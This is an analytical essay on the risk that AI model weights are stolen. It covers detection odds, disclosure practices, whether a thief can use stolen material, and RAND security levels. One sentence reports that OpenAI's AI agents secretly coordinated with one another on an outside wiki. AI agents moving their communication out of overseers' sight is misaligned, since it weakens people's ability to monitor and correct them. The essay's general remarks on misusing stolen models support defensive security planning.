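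Suppose the chance that a state wants the weights is 0.2 today, but a planner expects it to reach 0.8 in two years, which is how long new defences will take to build. If the other two numbers stay the same, the risk of theft is 3 per cent this year and 12 per cent when the defences are ready. The planner should design the defences for the higher risk, even though someone describing the present danger should report the lower one.

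The argument for planning around capability is strongest when defenders know what the adversary can do. With hacking they often don't, so their plans may rest on a guess. Hostile intent can also fade quickly, as it did at the end of the Cold War, and leave a country paying for defences it no longer needs.

Planning around a state's capability also makes more sense for defense than for sanctions or espionage. Securing the weights threatens nobody, so if the state never meant to steal them, the developer has only lost money and perhaps slowed its research. Sanctions, or breaking into the state's networks to see what it is planning, could create the hostility they were meant to guard against. A government that wants to punish a state for trying to steal weights therefore needs evidence that the state tried, not just that its hackers are skilled.

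## What the absence of detected intrusions shows

In 1976 a group of outside experts suggested to the American government that the Soviet Union might already have a new way of finding submarines, partly because nobody had seen one. An alarmed reader might similarly take the small number of publicly known thefts of AI model weights as a sign that the thieves are too skilled to catch. A sceptic might conclude that hardly anyone has stolen any. How much we can infer from the small number of known thefts depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public.

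### Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that official estimates underrated Soviet strategic weapons. In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let three outside groups examine the intelligence agencies' secret data and draw their own conclusions. The best known, usually called Team B, was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard specialist on Russia, and studied Soviet objectives. Team B acknowledged in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies had. Paul Wolfowitz, who was later deputy defence secretary during the invasion of Iraq, advised the team.

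American missile submarines could deter a nuclear attack only if the Soviets couldn't find them. Navies mostly find submarines by sound, but the Soviets were also researching non-acoustic methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetism or its wake. Since 1971 the agencies had repeatedly judged that the Soviets would not be able to find American submarines in the open ocean, and in 1975 they saw little potential for the Soviets to succeed in the next ten years.

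Team B pointed out that the Soviets were spending heavily on this research and that Americans did not fully understand some of the technology. The team concluded that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand" and could mean that the Soviets had deployed some non-acoustic systems and would soon deploy more.

The spending was a fair reason to think that the Soviets might succeed, but the failure to see a system was no evidence that they had. If the Soviets had deployed one, American intelligence would have had at least some chance of noticing it, so seeing nothing made a deployed system less likely, if only slightly. The team skipped the simplest explanation, that the research had not yet worked. Its reasoning was close to circular, because it relied on a prior belief in Soviet success to treat missing evidence as support for that belief. The team had better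 grounds for asking that neutral scientists review the Navy's closely held evidence, and for saying that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). It found that asking outsiders to check the estimates was legitimate and that Team B made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it concluded that choosing members from only one segment of opinion had predetermined the outcome. Team B also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the advisory board and the CIA director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Leaks then gave the press a garbled and one-sided version.

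The committee did not try to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without deciding whether it was accurate. The submarine passage is a counterexample, because its inference is faulty whatever the Soviets had. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise was little more than camouflage for an effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that it made sense to pick critics, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have picked people who had doubted the missile gap. Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy, which reprinted parts of the report in 2025 and credits it with exposing the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. That may be a fair defence of the report as a whole, but it doesn't make the argument about submarines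 valid.

### When silence counts as evidence

The absence of reported thefts is evidence against theft to the degree that a theft would probably have been detected and disclosed. This follows from what philosophers call the Law of Likelihood. An observation favours whichever of two explanations made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

If nobody has stolen a company's weights, silence is almost certain. If a theft would have had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, silence is twice as likely without a theft as with one, so it halves the odds of a theft. If a theft would have had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, silence is about 1.1 times as likely without one, and it should hardly change anyone's mind. In general, silence divides the odds of a theft by:

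1 ÷ (1 − the chance that a theft would have become public)

Absence of evidence is therefore evidence of absence, contrary to the popular saying, though it is very weak evidence when a theft would probably have stayed hidden. An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives a short proof. The probability of a theft before anyone looks for traces is a weighted average of the probabilities after finding traces and after finding none, so if finding traces would raise the probability, finding none must lower it.

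In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer rejects the rule that missing evidence counts only when people strongly expected to find it. He objects that scientists who study the distant past often cite missing evidence that they had little hope of finding, and he thinks they are justified because the gap gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The rule used here already allows for weak evidence. But his suggestion applies well to AI theft, since a lack of detected intrusions is a good reason to ask how closely a company watches its weights, even when it is uninformative about whether they were stolen.

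### A worked example

Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that someone has stolen a developer's weights, and that skilled and unskilled thieves are equally likely to have done it. The developer has a 0.1 chance of detecting a skilled thief and a 0.9 chance of detecting an unskilled one. It announces every theft it detects, never raises a false alarm, and has announced nothing so far.

| | Before | Chance of silence | Before × silence | After silence |
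|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.824 |
| Skilled theft | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Unskilled theft | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

The fourth column adds to 0.850, the total chance of silence. Dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The chance of any theft falls from 0.30 to about 0.18. The skilled thieves' share of possible thefts rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a skilled theft rises slightly, from 0.150 to 0.159.

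Silence can make a skilled theft more likely because it almost rules out an unskilled one, whose lost probability is shared among the remaining possibilities. In the same way, police who clear one suspect become a little more suspicious of the others. Most of the lost probability goes to "no theft", which rises from 0.70 to 0.82. If the only possibilities were a skilled theft and no theft, silence would slightly lower the odds of theft, from about 0.21 to 0.19.

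Team B could have made a limited argument of this kind. Finding no Soviet system largely ruled out a conspicuous one, which might have made a well-hidden one slightly more likely. But finding none would still have lowered the probability that the Soviets had any system at all.

Both sides in the argument about AI theft could quote these results misleadingly. A sceptic could correctly say that the absence of detected intrusions lowers the estimated risk of theft by about two-fifths. But the whole reduction comes from unskilled thieves, so it should not reassure a country worried about a capable foreign intelligence service. An alarmist could correctly say that a skilled thief would be behind 90 per cent of any undetected thefts, but listeners may think this means there is a 90 per cent chance that a skilled thief has the weights, when the chance is 16 per cent. The alarmist could add that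 a skilled theft is more likely given the absence of detected intrusions, without mentioning that the increase is less than one percentage point.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Nobody knows how often AI companies would detect the theft of their weights, but data on other break-ins give a rough idea. In the 2025 investigations covered by the security company Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone found out. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs with foreign companies, so insiders can be as hard to spot as hackers. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that lets hackers back into a network, the average was 393 days.

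The next table uses these figures to estimate how many break-ins would have been discovered after a given time. It makes the simplifying assumption that the chance of discovery is the same every day.

| Time since the break-in | Found, typical espionage | Found, BRICKSTORM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16% | 7% |
| 3 months | 40% | 21% |
| 1 year | 87% | 60% |
| 2 years | 98% | 84% |

Silence is therefore much better evidence against a theft two years ago than against one last month. But the percentages apply only to break-ins that somebody eventually finds, because Mandiant can't investigate the others. If half of all skilled break-ins are never found, the figures in the last column should be halved. A skilled break-in from three months ago would then have about a 10 per cent chance of having been found, as in the worked example, and one from a year ago about 30 per cent. With 0.3 in place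 of 0.1 in that example, silence would lower the chance of a skilled theft from 15 to 13 per cent instead of raising it.

The assumption that half of intrusions go undetected is a guess, and the true share could be much higher or lower. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for almost nine months, and Volt Typhoon kept some of its access for five years.

A company can also find an intruder without finding out what he took. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations often keep their logs, the records of activity on a network, for only 90 days. If the intruder arrived a year ago, the record of how he got in is gone, and the record of what he copied may be gone too. Some hackers also erase logs. A company could then truthfully say it has no evidence that its weights were stolen, even though its records could not have shown a theft. Missing logs can also lead to exaggeration.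 Mandiant warns that a company unable to establish what happened may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

Victims often learn about a break-in from somebody else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in 14 per cent. Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom. Spies have no reason to do this, and without those cases, outsiders made about 40 per cent of the discoveries. The figures cover every kind of break-in, so the share for espionage may be different. Even so, a company's statement that it has found nothing is stronger evidence that there was no break-in if government agencies and security firms have also been looking.

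According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, independent researchers broke into OpenAI in July 2026, reached a private store of its code, and reported this to the company. People familiar with OpenAI's systems said the store held algorithmic secrets but probably not model weights. The story became public in September. A spy who got as far would have kept quiet, so it would be more informative to know whether OpenAI's own monitoring had noticed the researchers before they got in touch.

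### When a company knows and the public doesn't

A company can detect a break-in and not disclose it. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) says that executives told staff in April 2023 and also told the board, but decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*.

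The public learned of the break-in from the *New York Times* on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff did. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources. The many other outlets that carried the story were relaying that one report.

OpenAI thought the hacker was acting alone and not for a state. Tweakers' *OpenAI hield diefstal bedrijfsgeheimen verborgen* notes that many companies report such cases so that investigators can check whether a state was involved. OpenAI may have been right, but by not telling the FBI it gave up a chance to have its belief checked.

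OpenAI knew about the break-in during those fifteen months and chose not to disclose it. It would have been wrong to infer from the silence that nobody had broken in, although the weights were apparently safe from this hacker. OpenAI's reason for staying quiet would also apply to a theft of weights, since weights are not customer data, but the company might well decide differently about so serious a loss. One case can't establish how often AI companies conceal break-ins, particularly when it became known only because people talked to a newspaper.

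Companies may also disclose an incident late. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that its AI agents had used a German wiki to coordinate with one another. The incident involved no theft, but the delay is another reason not to infer much from a few weeks without reported intrusions.

If the developer in the worked example announces only half of the thefts it detects, an outsider who hears of none can reasonably lower their estimate of the chance of a theft from 30 per cent to 24 per cent, rather than to 18. If it announces only a fifth, the outsider's estimate is still 28 per cent. The developer's security staff, who know that they have detected nothing, can reasonably put the chance at 18 per cent in either case. They and the outsider can therefore disagree about the risk without either having made a mistake.

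### What would make silence informative

Testing a company's monitoring would help show how likely the company is to detect a theft. The company could hire testers to copy a large dummy file from the machines that hold its weights, without warning the security staff. Mandiant recommends regular exercises in which testers imitate real hackers and the company measures how long its staff take to respond. It also advises companies to check that their most important machines are producing the records investigators would need.

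If the staff caught all 20 attempts, a true detection rate below about 86 per cent would be hard to believe, because a lower rate would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. That conclusion would hold only for thieves no better than the testers. But suppose that good results justified raising the estimated chance of detecting a skilled thief from 10 to 60 per cent. If the company announced everything it found, the absence of an announcement would then lower the chance that any theft had occurred from 30 to about 10 per cent, and the chance of a skilled theft from 15 to about 8 per cent.

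Independent auditors could check how long the company keeps its logs and whether an intruder could erase them. If they could also read the company's private list of incidents, they could say publicly whether it includes a theft of weights. This would remove much of the doubt about whether the company is hiding a theft it knows about, but not about thefts it never noticed. The auditors would need to be free to publish bad news, because otherwise their silence would be no more informative than the company's.

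A legal duty to report thefts could also help, depending on what it covered. A rule limited to customer data would not have covered the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, since the company says the hacker took none. If companies reported only to a government agency, and confidentially, officials would learn more but the public would not. To inform the public, the agency would have to publish at least the number of reports it received, even if it was zero.

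A duty to report thefts might also discourage companies from looking for them, because they would have to announce every theft they found. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by also requiring tests of companies' monitoring.

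## Whether a thief can use what is stolen

The harm from a theft of frontier AI would depend on what the thief could do with it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that the Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. But the Soviets could not use the information with the equipment they had, because making the propellers took more accurate computer-controlled milling machines. Stolen model weights are different because they are closer to a finished product than to instructions for making one.

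### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the ability to understand, reproduce and use outside knowledge. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) applied the term to companies, defining it as the ability to recognise the value of new information, "assimilate it, and apply it to commercial ends". They argued that this ability depends largely on what a company already knows. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal.

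A company's own research therefore helps it use other people's discoveries as well as make its own. Hiring experts can only partly replace that research, because new technical staff take a long time to fit in and much of what they need to know about the company's routines is unwritten. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it can no longer tell which discoveries matter. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

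The same stolen file can therefore be very valuable to one thief and almost worthless to another. For example, an unpublished method for training large models would be far more useful to a company that already trains them than to a criminal gang.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Many scholars of international relations assumed that a rising state could catch up cheaply by copying its rivals' weapons. Gilli and Gilli think this was true a century ago but no longer is. In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all existing ones obsolete. Germany had only about a decade of experience building warships, yet it copied the design within three to five years. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, their guns were about equally accurate.

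Weapons have since become much more complex, and manufacturing has to be far more precise. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Radar may detect a stealth aircraft if three of its screws stick out by even less than an eighth of an inch. Engineers learn to solve such problems through years of testing, and they can't write down everything they learn. Gilli and Gilli call this unwritten knowledge tacit. It is also organisational, because no single person has all of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could hand over only a fraction of what someone would need to copy it.

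The original maker can lose this knowledge too. When the United States tried to refurbish some nuclear warheads, it couldn't reproduce a material, codenamed Fogbank, that it had made in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and almost all the experts had left. Making the material again took ten years and cost more than $90 million. The United States had at least as much access to the surviving documents as any spy could have had, so the case is good evidence that documents alone may not be enough.

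China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had money, foreign investment and a great deal of stolen information, but Gilli and Gilli judged that twenty years later its aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they named engines and software as particular weaknesses and pointed out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

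Gilli and Gilli's evidence is consistent with China having gained something from spying. Without it, China might have needed thirty years to build an aircraft as good. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also suggests that their argument may not apply to simpler weapons such as cruise missiles, which many industrialised countries can make. Gilli and Gilli accept that timing matters. They noted in The Washington Post that engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. A country that has almost finished its own version might gain a great deal from one stolen detail.

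### From stolen files to a product

Jon Lindsay's doubts about Chinese espionage concern what happens after hackers copy the files. Somebody has to find the valuable ones, work out what they mean and get them to a company that can use them. The company then has to adapt its own products. In his HuffPost article, Lindsay doubted that China could make sense of "petabytes of stolen data" and thought the most sophisticated technology was especially hard to absorb.

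But Lindsay wrote in 2015, and absorptive capacity can grow. His argument is also weaker when a thief takes one thing he knows he wants.

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Ministry for State Security (the Stasi), found ways to make stolen technology easier for companies to use. Companies sent it lists of the technology they wanted, and it opened a branch office inside one of them, Carl Zeiss Jena. In November 1986, Zeiss asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered chip technology and manufacturing information in 1988, though the Stasi's records suggest this only partly met the request.

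### What East Germany gained from spying

The best evidence that stolen information can benefit the thief comes from these same records. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent over what productivity would have been without spying, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year.

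An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes the data. The Stasi's database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from almost 3,000 informants, with keywords for each. The two economists used the keywords to match 151,627 of these items to 16 industries. They tested whether East Germany gained ground on West Germany in the industries about which it had recently received more information. They allowed for how far behind each industry had started and for both countries' own research, measured by patent applications.

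The more stolen information an industry received, the more its productivity gap with West Germany narrowed. But the Stasi may have spied most for industries the government was already trying to improve, in which case its other efforts could explain the gains. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out by counting only information from informants who were already active when the period began. In a separate test, they used the sudden disappearance of some informants. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. The stolen information also didn't predict how other developed countries performed against West Germany, which it might have done if the link were a coincidence.

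These checks make it likely that the spying helped, but they can't completely rule out another explanation. A government that favoured electronics throughout might have recruited informants in the industry early and also helped it in other ways.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the 2017 version, West Germany's productivity was 189 per cent higher than East Germany's in 1989, and the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying. By that estimate, East Germany's relative productivity would have been about 2 per cent lower without spying, against 13.3 per cent in the published article. The published figure deserves more weight because it was peer-reviewed, but such a large change suggests that the total depends heavily on the method used.

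The results also support the idea of absorptive capacity. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and the gains were larger in industries that were already closer to the West German level. Spying limited West Germany's lead but did not eliminate it. In the 2017 version, the lead in electronics was 416 per cent in 1989 and would have been 562 per cent without the spying. Gilli and Gilli could therefore be right that espionage seldom closes the gap in advanced technology, even though it leaves the thief better off.

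Espionage also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis thought innovation suffered as the country spent more on stealing technology, and judged the programme a failure. Glitz and Meyersson agree that the programme harmed research but think it was beneficial overall.

The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that the economists are cautious about applying their findings today, because East Germany had a planned economy and faced a severe trade embargo, and spies now use different methods. But they still think countries with strong central governments, such as China, may turn stolen information into productivity in much the same way.

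### Model weights

The main reasons thieves gain less than expected from stolen weapon designs don't apply to model weights. Someone who steals an aircraft's design still has to build the aircraft, whereas a model's weights are already the result of the developer's training, including the benefit of whatever its engineers knew but couldn't write down. The thief can copy the weights exactly and as often as he likes. He also has much less to sort through than the hackers Lindsay described, provided he can find the right files.

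A thief still needs chips to run the model. Suppose it has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes in total. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, he needs at least ten chips for one copy, and a few more to hold the text the model is working on. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a state could easily run a stolen model for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers. Serving a hundred million customers would take far more chips.

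China has fewer of these chips than the United States. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited in Just Security, found that the United States controlled about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 per cent. Stealing a model would not close this gap. If both countries ran the same model on the same share of their chips, the United States could run about five copies for every Chinese one.

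The thief also needs serving software, which divides the model among many chips and handles users' requests. A thief who didn't also steal the developer's code would need engineers to work out the model's architecture and write their own software. They might also have to adapt the software to a different make of chip, on which the model could run more slowly. Chinese companies that build large models already have much of the knowledge this requires. A criminal gang or a small state would probably find it harder.

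A thief would need more to improve the model than to run it. He could train it further for his own purposes, but he couldn't learn from the weights how the developer chose the training data or which approaches it had tried and abandoned. To build the next model from scratch, he would need good methods of his own and many more chips.

### Algorithmic secrets and hardware designs

Absorptive capacity matters more for algorithmic secrets, because the thief gets knowledge instead of a finished product. Some secrets are easy to pass on. A formula that makes training cheaper might take one page to explain, and a skilled rival could start testing it the same day. Others are more like the knowledge lost with Fogbank, such as an engineer's ability to judge from experience whether a faltering training run is worth saving. Gilli and Gilli say that people pass on tacit knowledge best face to face, so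 a rival might gain more by recruiting an experienced employee than by stealing that employee's documents.

If a secret method halved the computing power needed to train a model, a developer that stole it could train a model of the same quality with half as many chips, and could use the method for later models too. The benefit would last until the developer would have discovered the method anyway or somebody published it, which might be much longer than a single model stays competitive. But the theft wouldn't provide more chips, so American companies using the same method would keep their fivefold advantage in computing capacity.

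Gilli and Gilli's argument applies best to chip designs. A design is useful only to someone who can manufacture the chip, and tiny errors can ruin it. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has testified that China hasn't overtaken the United States in AI mainly because it lacks access to advanced chips and can't produce them at scale. A stolen design wouldn't supply the missing factories, though it could help a chipmaker that was already close to producing something similar. East Germany collected far more information about computers and electronics than about any other industry, but it stayed far behind.

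Smuggling finished chips avoids the manufacturing problem. A senior American official said in February 2026 that the United States believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Just Security. A smuggled chip works immediately, as stolen weights do, but the smuggler can't copy it.

Data-centre designs are probably less valuable. Chinese companies already build large data centres, and even with a better plan for power and cooling, they would still need the chips to put inside. Such a plan might be more useful to someone who wanted to sabotage the building.

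### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model loses its advantage as the thief's own models improve. Just Security says that Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. If a thief copies the best American model when it is seven months ahead of his own and takes three months to put it to use, he has only four months before his own models match it.

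The current gap may be wider or narrower than the average. The table shows how many months of advantage a stolen model would give under different assumptions.

| How far ahead the stolen model is | 1 month to deploy | 3 months to deploy | 6 months to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 months | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 months | 11 | 9 | 6 |

A thief who is close behind the developer can probably deploy a stolen model quickly but has little to gain from it. The further behind the thief is, the more there is to gain, but getting the model working may take much longer.

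The developer also keeps improving its models. When the thief starts using the stolen model in month three, he is three months behind the developer instead of seven. By month seven the stolen model is seven months old, and he is as far behind as he would have been without it. Ro Khanna's warning about losing the American lead with a single click would hold in this example only if the thief could deploy the model instantly, and even then the developer's next improvement would begin to restore the lead.

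A thief who kept his access could steal one model after another. If he took the newest model once a year, he would be about 6.3 months behind on average, hardly better than the seven months he would be behind without stealing. Stealing every four months would cut the average to five months, and stealing every month would cut it to three and a half. But each theft would give the developer another chance to catch him. He might also neglect his own research, as East Germany seems to have done. If his own models fell twelve months behind and the developer then locked him out, he would be worse off than if he had never stolen anything.

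Further training could make a single theft more valuable. Suppose the thief's engineers can improve the stolen model half as fast as the developer improves its own, while the thief's other models improve at the same rate as the frontier. The stolen model would then stay ahead of those other models until month eleven, an advantage of eight months instead of four. If the engineers could match the developer's full speed, the stolen model would stay three months behind the frontier indefinitely. The thief could also distil the stolen model into its other models without needing fraudulent accounts.

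A thief could also gain more by stealing a model before its release. The seven-month figure presumably compares publicly available models. If a developer tests a model privately for four months before releasing it, and the thief copies it at the start of testing, the stolen model could be eleven months ahead of the thief's own. If he took three months to deploy it, his advantage would last eight months.

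A stolen model's lead over the thief's own models is a poor measure of the harm its dangerous capabilities could do. A developer might withhold a model because it is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. A thief could run it without the developer's filters, while most network defenders would have no access to it. Four months might be long enough to break into hundreds of networks, and hackers can keep that access for years, as Volt Typhoon did. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that help would be just as dangerous after better models appeared. Either use might need only enough chips to run a few copies of the model, so a chip shortage would protect American companies from a commercial rival more than it would protect the public from an attack.

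## Cautious planning and public claims

A thief could do lasting harm with a stolen model in a few months, so an AI company may sensibly protect its weights against foreign intelligence services before anyone knows whether those services are trying to steal them. The company is then relying on a planning assumption, which a defender makes about an attacker in order to design protection, without claiming that it is likely to be true. Outsiders can easily mistake this assumption for a report of what the attacker is doing.

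### Three statements that sound alike

If a company's head of security says "we design against theft by a foreign state", she is describing a choice. She can justify it without evidence that any state has attempted such a theft, as long as she shows that one is possible, that it would be very harmful and that the protection is worth its price.

The statement "a foreign state could steal our weights" is a factual claim, and it needs evidence of a way to do it. That evidence might be an unfixed flaw in the company's systems, together with examples of state hackers using similar flaws elsewhere. A demonstration is better evidence. The researchers who broke into OpenAI in July 2026 showed that a spy could probably have reached some of its algorithmic secrets, but they didn't show that any spy had done so.

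The claim "a foreign state is stealing our weights" needs evidence of a particular theft, such as records of the files leaving the network and good reasons for blaming that state. Someone who says a theft is likely needs evidence of both capability and intent. The word "threat" can refer to either claim, so a listener told that a company "faces the threat of state theft" doesn't know which one the speaker means.

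### Why designers assume a strong attacker

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in France, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets the whole system except the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but it may need years to replace a cipher that depends on nobody knowing how it works. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. They assume as a precaution that the enemy has the design, without claiming that a spy stole it.

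The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar approach to nuclear power plants. Its "design basis threat" describes the attackers that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to stop. The public version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, an employee who helps them, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Plants test their guards with mock assaults. A plant must meet the requirement even if it has never been attacked, and the requirement is not a forecast that it will be.

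Under the commission's rules, the design basis threat does not include an attack by an enemy state, because defending the country is the government's job. A planning assumption can therefore be demanding without being the worst case imaginable.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

AI companies have no official design basis threat, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), offers something similar. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report sorts attacks into five categories by the attackers' resources and describes a security level (SL) to match each category.

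| Security level | Attack it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months; or one employee with access | Up to $1 million |
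| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The same state can appear in the last two rows. RAND thought that the top states could carry out more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. RAND also makes a weaker claim about SL5 systems than about SL4 systems. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is built to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

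RAND also listed 38 ways of attacking and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each kind of attacker. Each score roughly represents the chance that a single operation using that method succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security, though it is easy to misread as the chance of a theft. RAND counted a method as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if he needed other methods to reach them. It considered whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, but assumed he was trying to steal weights.

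A score of 5 for a leading state doesn't mean the state will probably steal a frontier model, because the score leaves out how often states try and how well a particular AI company defends itself. RAND points out that repeated attempts could make the total risk much higher than the risk from one operation. If each operation had a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 independent operations would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

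RAND said that even the most advanced states rarely carry out the most expensive kind of operation. But many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of such attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, and the experts are inclined by profession to worry, but a planner can reasonably allow for the possibility that they are right. RAND also wrote that its levels do not in themselves imply how much security anyone needs.

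*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic secrets and keeps the same five kinds of attacker. It sets out what an organisation would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a certain secret from a certain kind of attacker. It leaves the organisation to decide whether the secret is worth protecting.

### Where developers stand in 2026

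Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which security level each one has reached. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" before giving her own estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The overall rating is one writer's judgement, and no outside auditor has confirmed it.

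If the rating is right, the companies' defences should stop most criminals but can't be relied on against leading state hackers. That supports the claim that a state could steal weights, but it isn't evidence that one has.

Anthropic's published plans also do not promise SL4. Its original policy, as Anthropic describes it, relied on "if-then" commitments: if a model passed certain capability levels, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. The company itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already has. According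 to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

RAND has become more optimistic about SL5. In 2024 it said that achieving this level was "currently not possible", but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that developers can now build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technology. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 report was about companies that serve customers over the internet, while the proposed facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so they wouldn't protect a model while it answered questions from millions of customers. RAND's claim is also about what developers could build.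 It is still asking for detailed designs and prototypes, and a finished facility might have flaws.

### What it is worth paying to reduce a small risk

A company can spend heavily against a theft that it thinks unlikely. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone steals its weights, and the theft would cause a loss of $10 billion. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss, is:

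0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million a year

Extra protection that halved the yearly risk to 1 per cent would reduce the expected annual loss by $100 million, so it is worth up to $100 million a year. Yet even without it, the chance of no theft in a given year is 98 per cent. The company could spend $60 million on the protection and truthfully tell reporters that it doesn't expect a theft. Over ten years, though, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent if the yearly risk stayed at 2 per cent.

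A security budget is poor evidence of how likely a company thinks a theft is. An expected loss of $200 million could come from a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 billion or a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. Someone who knows only the budget can't tell these apart.

The calculation also depends on who suffers the loss. If the company would bear only $3 billion of the $10 billion, and the rest would fall on others, such as victims of hackers using the stolen model, halving the risk is worth only $30 million a year to the company. It might then spend too little on security even if it judged the danger perfectly. But a company that couldn't survive the loss might reasonably pay more than its expected loss, much as people pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average.

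### Objections to planning for the worst

Critics of worst-case planning can fairly ask how much security would ever be enough. RAND's benchmark requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, but anyone can imagine an attacker who would get through eight. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

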